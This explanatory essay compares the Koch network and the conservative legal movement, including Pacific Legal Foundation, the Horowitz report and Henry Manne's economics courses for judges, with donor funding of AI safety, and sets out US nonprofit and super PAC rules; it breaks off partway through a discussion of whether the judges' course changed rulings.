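# The Koch network and the conservative legal movement as precedents for AI safety funding

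## What a donor-built policy ecosystem is

A donor-built policy ecosystem is a set of organisations, funded largely by a few donors, that together produce ideas, trained people, lawsuits, bills and political pressure. They divide the work. University centres and think tanks (research organisations that write about public policy for officials and journalists more than for scholars) supply the arguments. Fellowships supply people, nonprofit law firms bring cases, and advocacy groups lobby.

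Americans have been building such systems for about a century. In a 2006 lecture at Duke University, *How Effective is Conservative Philanthropy?*, Schambra traced the pattern to the Carnegie, Rockefeller and Russell Sage foundations. They paid for research universities, for early think tanks such as Brookings, and for turning law, medicine and social work into modern professions, because they believed trained experts should run public policy. From the 1970s conservative and libertarian donors built a rival set. Since about 2017 a small group of donors worried about advanced artificial intelligence has paid for research centres, fellowships and advocacy, and observers have noted the resemblance.

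### How private money may reach policy

Political giving in the United States takes a handful of legal forms, and a donor who wants to change policy usually needs more than one. Names like "501(c)(3)" refer to paragraphs of the federal tax code. The table summarizes the rules for nonprofits from Chung's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), a guide for members of Congress, and the rules for super PACs from the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024).

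| Form | Tax deduction for the donor | Lobbying | Election campaigns | Donors' names public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation, a 501(c)(3) with one or a few donors | Yes | Taxed from the first dollar | Forbidden | Yes, for large donors |
| Public charity, a 501(c)(3) with broad support | Yes | Allowed if not a "substantial part" of its work | Forbidden | Generally no |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Generally no | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed if not the main activity | Generally no |
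| Donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity | Yes, on paying in | As for a public charity | Forbidden | No |
| Super PAC | No | Not its function | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates and no coordination with them | Yes |

The deduction makes some kinds of influence cheaper than others. For a donor who saves 35 cents of tax on each dollar deducted, giving $1 million to a charity costs $650,000, while giving $1 million to an advocacy group costs the full million. Congress intends this difference. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the limits on charities' lobbying, reasoning that a tax exemption is a kind of subsidy and that Congress may decline to subsidise lobbying.

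It is unclear how much lobbying counts as "substantial". Courts have accepted shares between 5 and 20 per cent of spending. A public charity can instead opt for a numerical limit, which *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) describes. The charity can spend on lobbying 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of spending, then 15, 10 and 5 per cent of further slices, with lobbying capped at $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million can therefore spend up to $250,000 on lobbying, and one that spends $17 million reaches the cap. Fewer than 2 per cent of eligible charities choose this limit.

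Lobbying, though, has a narrower meaning in tax law than in ordinary speech. It covers attempts to influence legislation and, apparently, Senate votes on judges. It generally excludes nonpartisan research, testimony a legislature has requested, and dealings with courts and agencies on matters other than legislation. A charity can spend its whole budget on these activities without any of it counting toward the limit.

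The law is unclear about how much election campaigning an advocacy group may do. Campaigning cannot legally be the group's primary activity, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has never defined "primary" as a specific percentage. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The state of play for 501c4s*, the IRS has indicated a ceiling of half the group's activity, and some advisers prefer a limit of 30 or 40 per cent. In September 2025 a federal court found the IRS's test of political activity unconstitutionally vague. The ruling binds only the group that sued, and a clause in the IRS's funding law stops the agency from writing a clearer test.

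The usual response to these limits is to found two organisations, a charity for research and education and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying. They often share a brand and some staff, but they have to keep separate accounts because a charity whose money pays for campaigning can lose its tax exemption.

Disclosure rules have gaps that donors can use, including the donor-advised fund, an account at a charity called the sponsor. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in. Under the IRS definition, the sponsor then has legal control of the money, and the donor keeps the right to advise on where it goes. Sponsors nearly always take the advice. These accounts held $326 billion in 2024, according to TaxProf Blog's *The DAF Boom, in Political Context*. A foundation has to publish its grants and its major donors, whereas a sponsor publishes only the combined grants of all its accounts. A foundation that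 routes a grant through such an account therefore lists the sponsor on its public return, not the final recipient.

It is harder to establish how often donors do this for political reasons. In *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?*, Flannery and Mittendorf (2025) examined charities' tax returns for 2020 to 2022. They counted a charity as politically engaged if it did more than trivial lobbying or had ties to campaigning, usually through an affiliate. Sponsors of donor-advised funds gave to such charities at 1.7 times the rate of other givers, and sponsors that drew more of their revenue from foundations gave a larger share of it to these charities. This is consistent with the suspicion that some foundations use the accounts to hide grants, but doesn't prove it, because the returns don't link particular donors to particular grants.

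Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court held that Congress could not limit gifts to groups that only spend independently of candidates. A super PAC reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a donor may be a 501(c)(4), which can take unlimited gifts and need not name its own donors publicly, as the Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* explains. In *$1.4 billion in dark money* (2026), the journalist Judd Legum estimated that $1.4 billion came from such undisclosed sources in the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs and the closely related hybrid PACs spent $7.4 billion in all.

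Defenders of donor privacy consider it a right, and the courts have sometimes agreed, though critics see it as a gap in disclosure. In 2021 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a charity in the Koch network, persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down a California rule that made charities give the state their main donors' names.

### One idea, from grant to ruling

To see how the parts work together, suppose several states require a licence to charge for advice on cutting electricity bills, and a wealthy donor thinks the licence is useless.

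The donor's foundation gives $400,000 to a university centre. An economist there compares states with and without the licence and finds that the licence raises the price of advice without reducing complaints. A law professor at the same centre argues in a law review that paid advice is speech, so the First Amendment limits the state's power to license it. Almost nobody reads either article, but a think tank partly funded by the same foundation turns them into a six-page paper and a newspaper column. So far all of this is research and education, and the donor has deducted the full amount from taxable income.

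Meanwhile the foundation pays for a summer seminar where students read the law professor's article. One of them takes a job with a state legislator, and another clerks for a federal judge. Both have heard the argument from people they respect and know whom to call for a draft bill, though neither takes orders from the donor.

When the legislator introduces that bill, the think tank's sister organisation, a 501(c)(4), hires lobbyists and urges voters to write to their legislators. Two states repeal the licence. In a third, the licensed advisers object, and a committee chairman lets the bill die. A super PAC that the donor has given to runs advertisements against him at the next election, but he wins.

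The remaining route is through the courts. A public-interest law firm, which is a nonprofit that brings cases to change the law rather than to earn fees, finds a retired electrician whom the third state has fined for charging his neighbours $40 each, and represents him for free. Lawsuits don't count as lobbying, so the firm can stay a charity and the donor can deduct the gift. Other grantees file supporting briefs, and the economist testifies. Eleven years after the first grant, an appeals court accepts the law professor's theory. The precedent binds every federal trial court in the circuit, including those in states whose legislatures never debated the licence.

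The donor could have lost at several points. The economist might have found that complaints did fall, or the judges might have thought the theory absurd. The effect of the donor's money is also hard to tell, because a company that sells bill advice might have brought the same case five years earlier at its own expense. Both difficulties also arise with real donors, whose admirers and enemies both have reasons to exaggerate what the money did.

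### The two precedents and the newer case

The Koch network consists of the foundations, institutes, advocacy groups and allied donors around Charles Koch, a Kansas industrialist, and, until his death in 2019, his brother David. Its politics are broadly libertarian, favouring lower taxes, lighter regulation and a smaller state. It is the better precedent for funding a wide range of work, because it came to cover nearly every stage in the electricity example, from university programmes to election campaigns.

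The conservative legal movement focused on the courts. In the 1970s, its scholars, societies, law firms and donors set out to move American law to the right. They opposed the law schools, bar groups, foundations and firms that had supported liberal legal change, which the political scientist Steven Teles calls the liberal legal network. Donors such as the John M. Olin Foundation funded law and economics, the study of how legal rules affect incentives and costs. Others funded public-interest law firms and the Federalist Society, a group of conservative and libertarian lawyers and students.

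The newer case grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) dates the movement from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Many adherents came to think that AI safety was among the most valuable causes. AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and catastrophic misuse. A good number of adherents went to work for the leading AI companies, so the movement is partly inside the industry it worries about.

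The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all its causes, which include malaria vaccines and housing reform. It has funded AI safety since 2015 because it believes the market underinvests in caution, since companies gain the rewards of more capable AI immediately while the risks come later and fall on other people.

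Pairing a charity with an advocacy group is not distinctive to donor-built ecosystems. The American Civil Liberties Union and the National Rifle Association both do it, so finding such a pair among AI safety organisations shows little more than a choice of legal structure. AI safety funding closely resembles the older cases only if steady money from a few people produced scholars and officials who would not otherwise have been there, and if those scholars and officials then changed policy. The difference in timescale is one reason to doubt the resemblance. In Schambra's account, conservative donors succeeded by giving broad, open-ended support for decades, whereas Coefficient Giving writes of a "narrow window" in which to put safeguards on AI.

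### Three uses of the comparison

People compare donor networks for different purposes, and each purpose calls for different evidence. Some want a model to follow. In the 1970s Irving Kristol, the essayist who did most to define neoconservatism, told business donors to stop paying for stale pro-business publicity and to copy the intellectual institutions that progressive foundations had built. The Olin, Scaife and Bradley foundations followed his advice. Anyone who wants to copy these foundations now needs to know which parts of their work produced results, and whether those parts would work for a different cause.

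The comparison also serves as an accusation. Critics of the conservative foundations said, in Schambra's paraphrase, that they had built a "deadly efficient intellectual fighting machine". Effective altruists now face similar charges. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the American military, one of several attacks by officials that Forlini collected. In the quoted remarks, the officials attack the movement's ideology and draw no parallel with the Kochs, but they too encourage the public to distrust an argument because of the people behind it. Knowing who funded a claim about electricity licences, or about AI, does not settle whether it is true, but voters can fairly ask, and the disclosure rules often leave them without an answer.

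Scholars use the comparison to find causes, which requires looking at failures as well as successes and asking what would have happened without the money. Schambra's lecture does some of this, although he was a conservative judging a field he worked in. He argued that the liberal reforms of the 1960s had lost public confidence before most of the conservative think tanks existed, so their donors could not have caused this. He also argued that businesses would have paid for free-market economics anyway, and churches for the defence of traditional values. In his view, the foundations' one indispensable contribution was to pay for scholarship on the American founding, which gave quarrelling conservatives a common language. He offered no measurements in support, and thought that demanding them would have driven the donors out of the field before the work had time to succeed.

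## Free-market donors and the first conservative law firms, 1945 to 1980

Free-market donors had a theory of how ideas change policy long before they had law firms. It came from *The Intellectuals and Socialism*, a 1949 essay by Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist in London who wanted to revive liberalism in its older sense of free trade and limited government. Hayek argued that socialism had always begun with theorists rather than workers, and that intellectuals took it up and persuaded the working class to adopt it only after long effort. He thought the more active intellectuals had turned to socialism by the end of the nineteenth century in Germany, by about the First World War in England and France, and after the Second World War in the United States. Conservatives, he wrote, had meanwhile appealed directly to individual voters, usually without success.

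Hayek defined intellectuals as "secondhand dealers in ideas". They included journalists, teachers, ministers, novelists and cartoonists, as well as scientists and doctors when people listened to them on subjects outside their own field. They did not need to be original or even especially bright. Their power came from deciding which experts and facts the public heard about. Owning or running the places where intellectuals worked gave conservatives little control. Newspapers owned by capitalists and universities run by conservative boards still spread socialist ideas, because the staff followed their own convictions in their daily work.

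Hayek therefore advised liberals to offer a programme bold enough to excite clever people and to leave the compromises to politicians. He also warned them to be careful with businessmen. A free-market thinker who took whatever support business offered would lose standing with the intellectuals he needed, and people who know the present system well often want to keep parts of it that free-market principles can't justify. The first conservative law firms ran into this problem about thirty years later.

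Hayek had begun acting on the essay's ideas before it appeared, founding the Mont Pelerin Society, an international society of free-market thinkers, in 1947. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), written for Open Philanthropy, reports that Hayek used the society and other venues to win scholars and funders over to a strategy that would take decades. He also arranged for the Volker Fund, a foundation in Kansas City, to pay to bring the economist Aaron Director to the University of Chicago, where Director became one of the founders of law and economics. Muehlhauser doubts that strategy alone explains the later success of free-market ideas. They became government policy only after the stagflation of the 1970s had discredited the alternative, and they also appealed to large companies and rich people, who could pay to spread them.

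### The liberal legal network

From the 1930s, most institutions of the American legal profession moved left, though Chicago was an exception. Teles begins *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) with this shift because it helps explain why conservatives could win elections but keep losing in court.

The New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's expansion of the federal government, drew liberal lawyers into the new agencies, and many of them later moved to law firms and law faculties. In 1963 the Supreme Court required states to provide lawyers for criminal defendants who could not afford one, which greatly expanded legal aid, a field that tended to attract lawyers on the left. The number of full-time law professors grew by nearly 250 per cent between 1962 and 1977, according to the Claremont Review of Books in its review of Teles, so law schools did much of their hiring just as their students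 were becoming more liberal. In the 1950s the leaders of the American Bar Association attacked public funding of lawyers for the poor as creeping socialism, but by the late 1960s the association was defending such funding against Republicans.

The Ford Foundation funded several of these institutions at once. It started with legal-aid organisations and law-school programmes in the 1950s, and later became the main backer of the new public-interest law firms. These firms argued that the market for lawyers left some interests unrepresented. A factory can hire counsel, but the thousands of people who breathe its smoke each have too little at stake to do so. Foundation grants paid for lawyers to represent such interests, and freed those lawyers from clients whose aims might differ from their own. *Conservative Lawyers and the Contest over the Meaning of "Public Interest Law"* (Southworth, 2005)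 reports that there were more than ninety such organisations by 1976, with over 600 lawyers.

The Center for Law and Social Policy in Washington was one of the models for the rest. Its co-founder Charles Halpern had worked at a corporate firm where lawyers read the Federal Register, the government's daily record of new rules, on behalf of business clients. He wanted lawyers to do the same for the public. The centre started on small foundation grants and ran a training programme with five law schools, including Yale and Stanford. It became known in the spring of 1970 through successes in lawsuits over the Alaska pipeline and the pesticide DDT, and a major Ford Foundation grant followed, according to *Public interest law* (1976).

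Each part of the network helped the others. Law-school clinics supplied the firms with free labour and produced more activist professors. When the IRS suspended rulings on charitable status for most public-interest firms in 1970, some of Washington's most prominent corporate law firms and former leaders of the bar pressed the agency to accept the firms as charities. This network, too, was partly a policy ecosystem built by donors, though Ford was lucky that the institutions it funded were already moving in the direction it wanted.

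### The Powell memorandum

In August 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer in Richmond, Virginia, sent a confidential memo to a friend at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby. Less than two months later President Nixon nominated him to the Supreme Court.

*The Powell Memorandum* (1971) warned that the free enterprise system was under attack. Powell worried less about revolutionaries than about respectable critics in universities, churches and the press, and he described the consumer advocate Ralph Nader as perhaps the most effective opponent business had. He complained that companies had responded with "appeasement, ineptitude and ignoring the problem". He suggested that each corporation assign a senior executive to fight back, and that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce coordinate the effort over many years. The Chamber would employ respected scholars and trained speakers,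 review textbooks, insist on equal time for business speakers on campus and press university trustees for a better balance of views among the faculty. Powell also wanted business to follow liberal groups into the courts, writing that the judiciary might be the most important instrument of social, economic and political change.

The memo was slow to become famous. The columnist Jack Anderson published extracts in September 1972, and the Chamber then printed it in full. Interest revived only in the early 1990s, when the Alliance for Justice, a liberal group, featured the memo in a report, according to Washington and Lee University School of Law's *Powell Memorandum*, a history by the archive that holds Powell's papers. Many writers on the left have since treated the memo as the plan for everything conservatives built afterwards. An article in The Nation (2024) still described it as the strategy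 for a corporate counterrevolution.

Mark Schmitt, a liberal policy analyst, wrote in The American Prospect (2005) that he had found little evidence that the Powell memo built the right. Most histories of the right gave the memo no importance. Accuracy in Media, the kind of press monitor Powell had in mind, was already two years old when he wrote. The memo reportedly stirred up the brewer Joseph Coors, but he had already committed money to what became the Heritage Foundation. Powell had also expected the Chamber to do most of the work itself, which it didn't. Schmitt suspected that liberals liked the story because it made rebuilding the left look manageable, as if it too could be done with a memo. He conceded that the memo had some influence on the founding of Pacific Legal Foundation in 1973, by way of the national Chamber and then the California Chamber.

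Southworth also traces the National Chamber Litigation Center, which has represented business in court since 1977, to Powell's proposal. In a later article, Southworth (2025) gives Powell "some credit" for persuading business to invest in litigation, which seems about right. But there is little evidence that his memo guided the conservative foundations, whose money mattered more in the end.

### Pacific Legal Foundation and its copies

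Pacific Legal's founders also had a more immediate grievance than anything in Powell's memo. Ronald Zumbrun and several colleagues had worked for Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, and had watched welfare-rights groups overwhelm the state with lawsuits. Zumbrun said public attorneys were "hopelessly outmanned". Decker's *Political Investment, the Grassroots, and Policy Change* describes how they left the administration to set up a nonprofit that would help defend it. J. Simon Fluor, whose construction business built refineries and pipelines, supplied the first money. Zumbrun then sought more from conservative foundations and from business leaders active in the Chamber.

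To qualify as a charity, Pacific Legal had to represent a broad public interest that could not pay for its own lawyers. Its founders adapted the liberal firms' argument, reasoning that if environmental groups could speak for people who breathed the air, Pacific Legal could speak for taxpayers and small businesses. Liberals found this hard to accept from a firm with corporate donors, and one compared calling Pacific Legal a public-interest firm to counting ketchup as a vegetable under Reagan's school-lunch rules.

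By 1978 an umbrella group called the National Legal Center for the Public Interest had created six more firms, in Atlanta, Chicago, Kansas City, Denver, Philadelphia and Washington. The Olin and Scaife foundations and the Pew Freedom Trust supported firms of this kind, and companies gave to them directly. According to *Citizen Scaife* (1981), Pacific Legal was then the largest of a dozen conservative legal groups that the Mellon heir Richard Mellon Scaife had helped fund.

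The firms mostly took part in other people's cases by filing amicus briefs, which are arguments that an outsider submits to a court. One founder told Southworth, who interviewed 72 conservative and libertarian lawyers for her study, that he wanted to change the psychology of regulators. An official who had been giving way to environmentalists to avoid a lawsuit would now expect one whichever way he ruled.

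Teles judges that this first generation of firms largely failed, and he attributes much of the failure to their being organised by region. A regional firm took up whatever disputes arose locally and never mastered one subject, whereas Nader's Center for Auto Safety worked only on auto safety. Regional firms were also far from the federal agencies and committees that now made the important decisions. A lawyer in Southworth's study thought that the Environmental Defense Fund gained more from informal lunches with the head of the Environmental Protection Agency than from its lawsuits, and that nobody could do the same from Sacramento.

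Because the firms were regional, they also depended on money from local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles when those principles threatened their profits. For example, a state permit system that let only a few companies carry freight would be an obvious target for a free-market law firm, but a firm with one of those companies on its board would be unlikely to challenge it.

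Teles's remaining criticism is that the firms only reacted to liberal lawsuits. They could slow their opponents down, but they had not worked out what they wanted the law to become. Southworth reports that many of them failed within the decade.

### The Horowitz report

In the late 1970s Michael Horowitz, a lawyer who later became general counsel of the White House budget office under Reagan, persuaded the Scaife Foundation to pay for a study of the conservative firms. The report he produced in 1980 was scathing about many of the foundation's own grantees, whose lawyers he considered, for the most part, "appallingly mediocre". Muehlhauser and Southworth between them give the substance of his advice:

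1. Conservatives had to repair their moral reputation. Law students believed that they could either serve the public, which meant enlarging the government, or sell out to a corporate firm. Horowitz wanted them to see that a caring and thoughtful person could reject the left's views.
2. Firms should organise by issue or function, and stop dividing the country into regions.
3. Most of them should work in or near Washington.
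4. They should depend less on business. Companies could afford their own lawyers, and nobody would believe that a firm living on their donations spoke for the public.
5. They should compete with liberals in the universities. That meant building ties with professors and hiring law-review editors, former judges' clerks and graduates of the leading law schools.
6. Donors should pay for a long intellectual contest. Amicus briefs were easy to count and achieved little.

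Horowitz also complained that conservatives had no say in choosing judges, and he urged foundations to stop funding most of the existing firms. His advice on business and patience resembles Hayek's, but he drew it from studying the liberal firms, which he thought conservatives had copied without understanding why they worked.

The donors listened to Horowitz. During the 1980s they withdrew support from many of the firms founded in the 1970s, and by the 1990s they had moved their money to groups that fitted his description, including the Federalist Society and a second generation of law firms. They paid for books and paid scholars to plan long sequences of cases. They also began to coordinate, with Michael Joyce at the Olin Foundation, Richard Larry at Scaife and Leslie Lenkowsky at Smith Richardson keeping track of one another's grants. A veteran activist told Southworth that if five foundations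 each know the others are giving a group $50,000, they can expect more from it.

The journalist David Daley argues in The Atlantic's *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement* that an account of how the right captured the courts should start with Horowitz, not Powell. The case for Horowitz is stronger, because his report circulated among the donors and they then did much of what he recommended. It is less clear that they needed him, and he may have hastened a change that was already coming. Other reports reached similar conclusions, and Irving Kristol had been telling businessmen to invest in ideas since the mid-1970s. The donors could also see that Henry Manne's economics seminars for law professors were working.

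### What the first firms won

Decker's history of the conservative firms, *The Other Rights Revolution* (2016), suggests that the verdict of failure is too sweeping for at least two of them. Within a year of its founding, Pacific Legal had moved from defensive work to suing government agencies on behalf of property owners. Its main target was the California Coastal Commission, which protects the shoreline and the public's access to beaches. An early case, over the commission's decision to stop Viktoria Consiglio from building a house on the coast, failed (Magee 2018, *Rights and Right-Wing Lawyers*, a review of Decker's book). The firm kept bringing such cases for a decade, which shows that it had an agenda. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that one of the commission's most effective tools, demanding public access across private land in return for a building permit, was unconstitutional.

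The other is Mountain States Legal Foundation in Denver, which Joseph Coors bankrolled and a lawyer named James Watt ran. In its first important case, it asked the courts to review the environmental studies behind a federal decision to reduce ranchers' grazing leases. The courts agreed, and conservative firms could now use environmentalists' delaying tactics against regulators. Being regional helped the firm because the federal government owns large parts of the West and very little of the East. In Decker's account, a conservative politics of property rights therefore grew out of western disputes that lawyers in Philadelphia did not encounter.

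These firms also reached Washington through the Reagan administration, which hired several of their lawyers, including Watt as Secretary of the Interior. In government, these lawyers argued for stronger property rights than more traditional Republican lawyers would accept. Decker counts the appointments as a return on the donors' investment. Teles's criticisms of the firms' location and caseload do not account for them.

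None of this answers the criticisms of the firms in Chicago, Kansas City or Philadelphia. Decker's best evidence comes from the two organisations that Horowitz exempted from many of his criticisms in 1980, though he still faulted them for being too far from Washington. The grazing case also gives some support to Teles's argument about business money, since ranchers who want to keep their leases on public land are not obviously defending the free market. Decker also agrees with Teles that the movement's history is full of bad choices and failed institutions.

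The disagreement is partly about when to judge results. Pacific Legal won its Supreme Court case fourteen years after it opened and seven years after Horowitz's report, so a donor reviewing the firm in 1980 could reasonably have given up on it. The victory also did not settle the matter in California, where Pacific Legal never turned ordinary voters against the Coastal Commission. In the 1990s Pete Wilson, a Republican governor, signed a bill that increased the commission's power.

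## Law and economics: training judges and funding law schools, from the 1970s

Henry Manne, a law professor, had been competing with liberals in the universities for nine years when Michael Horowitz told conservative donors to do so in 1980. Manne taught economics first to other law professors and then to federal judges. The John M. Olin Foundation paid for some of his work and went on to fund centres for law and economics at the country's leading law schools. Teles calls law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in American law in the thirty years before his book, judging by how many law professors took it up.

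### How the method works

The standard example of law and economics is negligence. Someone hurt in an accident can usually recover money only if the other side took too little care, so judges have to decide how much care is enough. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor. A person is negligent for not taking a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss if it happens.

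Suppose a warehouse has an open loading dock. Each year there is a 1 in 50 chance that someone falls off it, and a fall costs the victim $100,000, so the expected loss is $2,000 a year. A railing would cost $1,200 a year and prevent three quarters of the falls, which saves $1,500. The railing saves more than it costs, so an owner who goes without it is negligent and has to pay for any fall. A warning light would cost another $800 a year and prevent the remaining falls, but those account for only $500 of expected loss, so an owner who has the railing but no light is not negligent.

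Economists defend this rule because it minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. That cost is $2,000 a year with no precautions, $1,700 with the railing, and $2,000 with both the railing and the light. The rule also gives the owner a selfish reason to install the railing, which costs $1,200 a year, less than the $2,000 in damages the owner could expect to pay without it.

Economists apply the same arithmetic to crime. If a thief has a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine for stealing $500 has to exceed $5,000 for the theft to lose money on average. Judges had traditionally justified sentences as retribution or reform, so deterrence in this sense was fairly new to them.

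But a driver who falls off the dock despite the railing gets nothing and bears the whole $100,000. *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, objects to this because economists normally call a change an efficient improvement only if nobody ends up worse off, and a lawsuit always has a loser. This is a good objection to judges treating the lowest total cost as the goal of the law. It has less force against using economics to predict a rule's effects, which is how many scholars now describe their work. Chilton, Macey and Versteeg (2026), in *Contemporary Law and Economics*, define the field without mentioning efficiency, as the social-scientific study of legal questions, typically informed by economics.

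### Manne's seminars and the Miami centre

Manne had law degrees from Yale and from Chicago, where Aaron Director taught. According to ProMarket (2025), his research on corporate law was important, but his institutions were more important. From 1968 he worked at the University of Rochester, planning a law school that the university never found the money to build. In 1971 he started a cheaper project there, a summer Economics Institute for Law Professors.

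Manne (1993) describes the institute in a history of the law school he later ran. Distinguished economists taught 25 law professors for three and a half weeks, later shortened to two weeks. They covered microeconomics, the study of how people and firms behave in markets. In the early years, they left the professors to connect it to law themselves, with the help of Richard Posner's textbook *Economic Analysis of Law*. Participants called the course "Pareto in the Pines", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. By 1976 it had five applicants for every place, according to *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Manne in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Close to 600 professors had taken it by 1993, and Manne believed that every major American law school then had at least one professor with this kind of training.

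Manne's timing was good. Law professors had worried for decades that their scholarship was little more than what practising lawyers did, and they had already tried psychoanalysis and sociology as remedies. Gindis and Medema, in *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines, and the Origins of the Law and Economics Movement*, credit Manne with driving the field's spread but think he would have failed if law schools had not already wanted social science. In 1970 Guido Calabresi of Yale published an economic study of accident law, which reassured professors who distrusted anything from Chicago. There was also plenty left to write about. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that he could have an idea and see a major law review accept the article four days later.

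In 1974 Manne moved to the University of Miami and founded the Law and Economics Center. It held conferences for scholars who had been working alone, and in 1975 it ran courses for congressional aides and law review editors. By 1980 its newsletter went to more than 1,200 academics. Manne called himself the field's only full-time missionary, according to *Law and Economics under the Palms*, Gindis's archival study of these years.

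The centre also used Olin Foundation money to give fellowships to economists who wanted a law degree. Teles reports that 16 of the 33 Olin fellows took academic posts, mostly in law schools. That is a high rate for a talent pipeline, though economists who go to law school are more likely than most people to want to be professors.

Manne moved the centre to Emory University in Atlanta in 1980. He moved it again in 1986, when he became dean of the law school at George Mason University in Virginia, which later became a favourite of Koch donors. As dean, he hired professors with a background in economics, sent two existing faculty members to study for doctorates in the subject at the school's expense, and required every first-year student to take a long course in statistics, accounting, finance and economics.

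### The course for federal judges

Manne did not know any federal judges when he invited all of them to a course in November 1976. *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (Butler 1999) gives the fullest account of what followed. Butler is sympathetic to Manne. He had been an Olin fellow and a director of the centre, and he describes Manne as his mentor and golfing buddy, though he also resigned from the centre in anger.

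The course took place at a club on Key Largo in Florida and lasted two and a half weeks. Manne hoped for 25 judges and got 19. He accepted applicants in the order they applied, so that nobody could accuse him of choosing judges a donor wanted to reach. From 1977 until the late 1980s, the course lasted two weeks and had more applicants than places.

Most of the teaching was ordinary price theory. At the 1991 course, in Tucson, Armen Alchian of UCLA spent the first four mornings on demand, prices, capital and production. Other economists then covered corporations, monopoly, statistics, property rights and trade. Only the last morning was spent on law and economics itself. When judges asked Manne how to use the material in their cases, he told them that was their problem.

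Manne maintained that he taught economics as a science, without politics. The early teachers included Milton Friedman, the best-known free-market economist in the country, and Paul Samuelson, who said he came to provide ideological balance. But Samuelson mostly lectured on investing and free trade, and many judges found him fairly conservative. George Priest, a Yale professor who taught on the programmes, thought there was little balance, remarking that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous."

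That remark comes from *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024), in which three economists studied the course's effects and collected some of what its teachers said. In one lecture, Alchian said that if crushing a capsule would clean all the air in Los Angeles, he would refuse to do it. He argued that rents are lower where the air is bad, so cleaning it would raise rents for poor Black tenants in Watts by $20 a month, for an improvement they had learned to live without. The prediction about rents is standard economics, but whether the tenants would be worse off depends on how much they value cleaner air, which price theory alone can't determine.

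Judges came partly for the resorts and partly to learn economics. The centre paid all their expenses at good resorts in high season, and they could bring their families. One judge wrote to Manne that he remembered the stone crab, pecan pie and snorkelling more vividly than the economics. Judges could go to easier conferences in equally pleasant places, but many had never studied economics and were facing a wave of cases under the new regulatory laws of the early 1970s. Thomas Griesa, a judge in New York, spent most of his free time on his balcony, struggling through the reading. Robert Carter, who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". He still returned for two more courses, because the first had taught him to ask what a social good would cost.

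Teles reports that 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one of Manne's courses by 1990. They included 67 judges on the courts of appeals and the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. The share had fallen to about 30 per cent by 1999. Butler suggests several causes, including working spouses and a possible dislike of the subject among Bill Clinton's appointees, but he gives most weight to the field's success, since younger judges had already encountered economics in law school. The Law and Economics Center has since listed a three-day course for up to 30 judges, although Manne had thought that two or three days of economics might do more harm than good.

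### The Olin Foundation and the elite law schools

Manne raised money from any willing donor. He told Teles that he had written to eleven large corporations asking each for $10,000, in an appeal that focused on antitrust law, the rules against monopoly. Ten paid within a few weeks and the eleventh soon after. According to Naked Capitalism's *Ruling for the Rich* (2026), a critical account, he had more than 200 sponsors in all, including the brewer Coors.

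The Olin Foundation began as one of these donors and became by far the largest. Its staff learned of the field from Manne, read about it, and then planned their own grants instead of waiting for his proposals. Philanthropy Daily lists James Piereson of Olin among the long-serving foundation heads who practised spread betting, giving small sums to many people and expecting most to fail. Olin's law school grants, however, were larger and backed an approach that had already worked at Miami.

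From the early 1980s Olin paid for programmes, and sometimes centres, at the most prestigious law schools. Teles argues, in a passage quoted in Heilbrunn's (2010) review of his book, that conservatives had to "change the ideas of legal elites" before they could change what courts did. The leading schools produce a disproportionate share of federal judges, so a course at Yale reaches future judges decades before they are appointed. Other law schools also copy the leading ones. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, their rivals felt they needed them too, and between 1986 and 1989 Olin money helped to start them at Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto.

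Economics was also easier for a liberal faculty to accept than an openly conservative programme would have been. It was an established discipline, and respected professors with no tie to Chicago already used it.

Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million (more than $9 million in 2017 dollars) to build up law and economics from 1985 to 1989. That averages about $890,000 a year, almost exactly what Manne's centre alone was spending each year by 1993. The true total may well be higher, but even a few times as much would be a modest price for a place in the curriculum of a dozen leading law schools.

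### Did the course change how judges ruled?

Conservative judges may have been keener to study free-market economics, so the course may not have changed anyone's mind. In the final version of their study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) tried to separate the course's effect from differences in who chose to attend. They matched lists of who attended and when to about 200,000 published appeals decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003.

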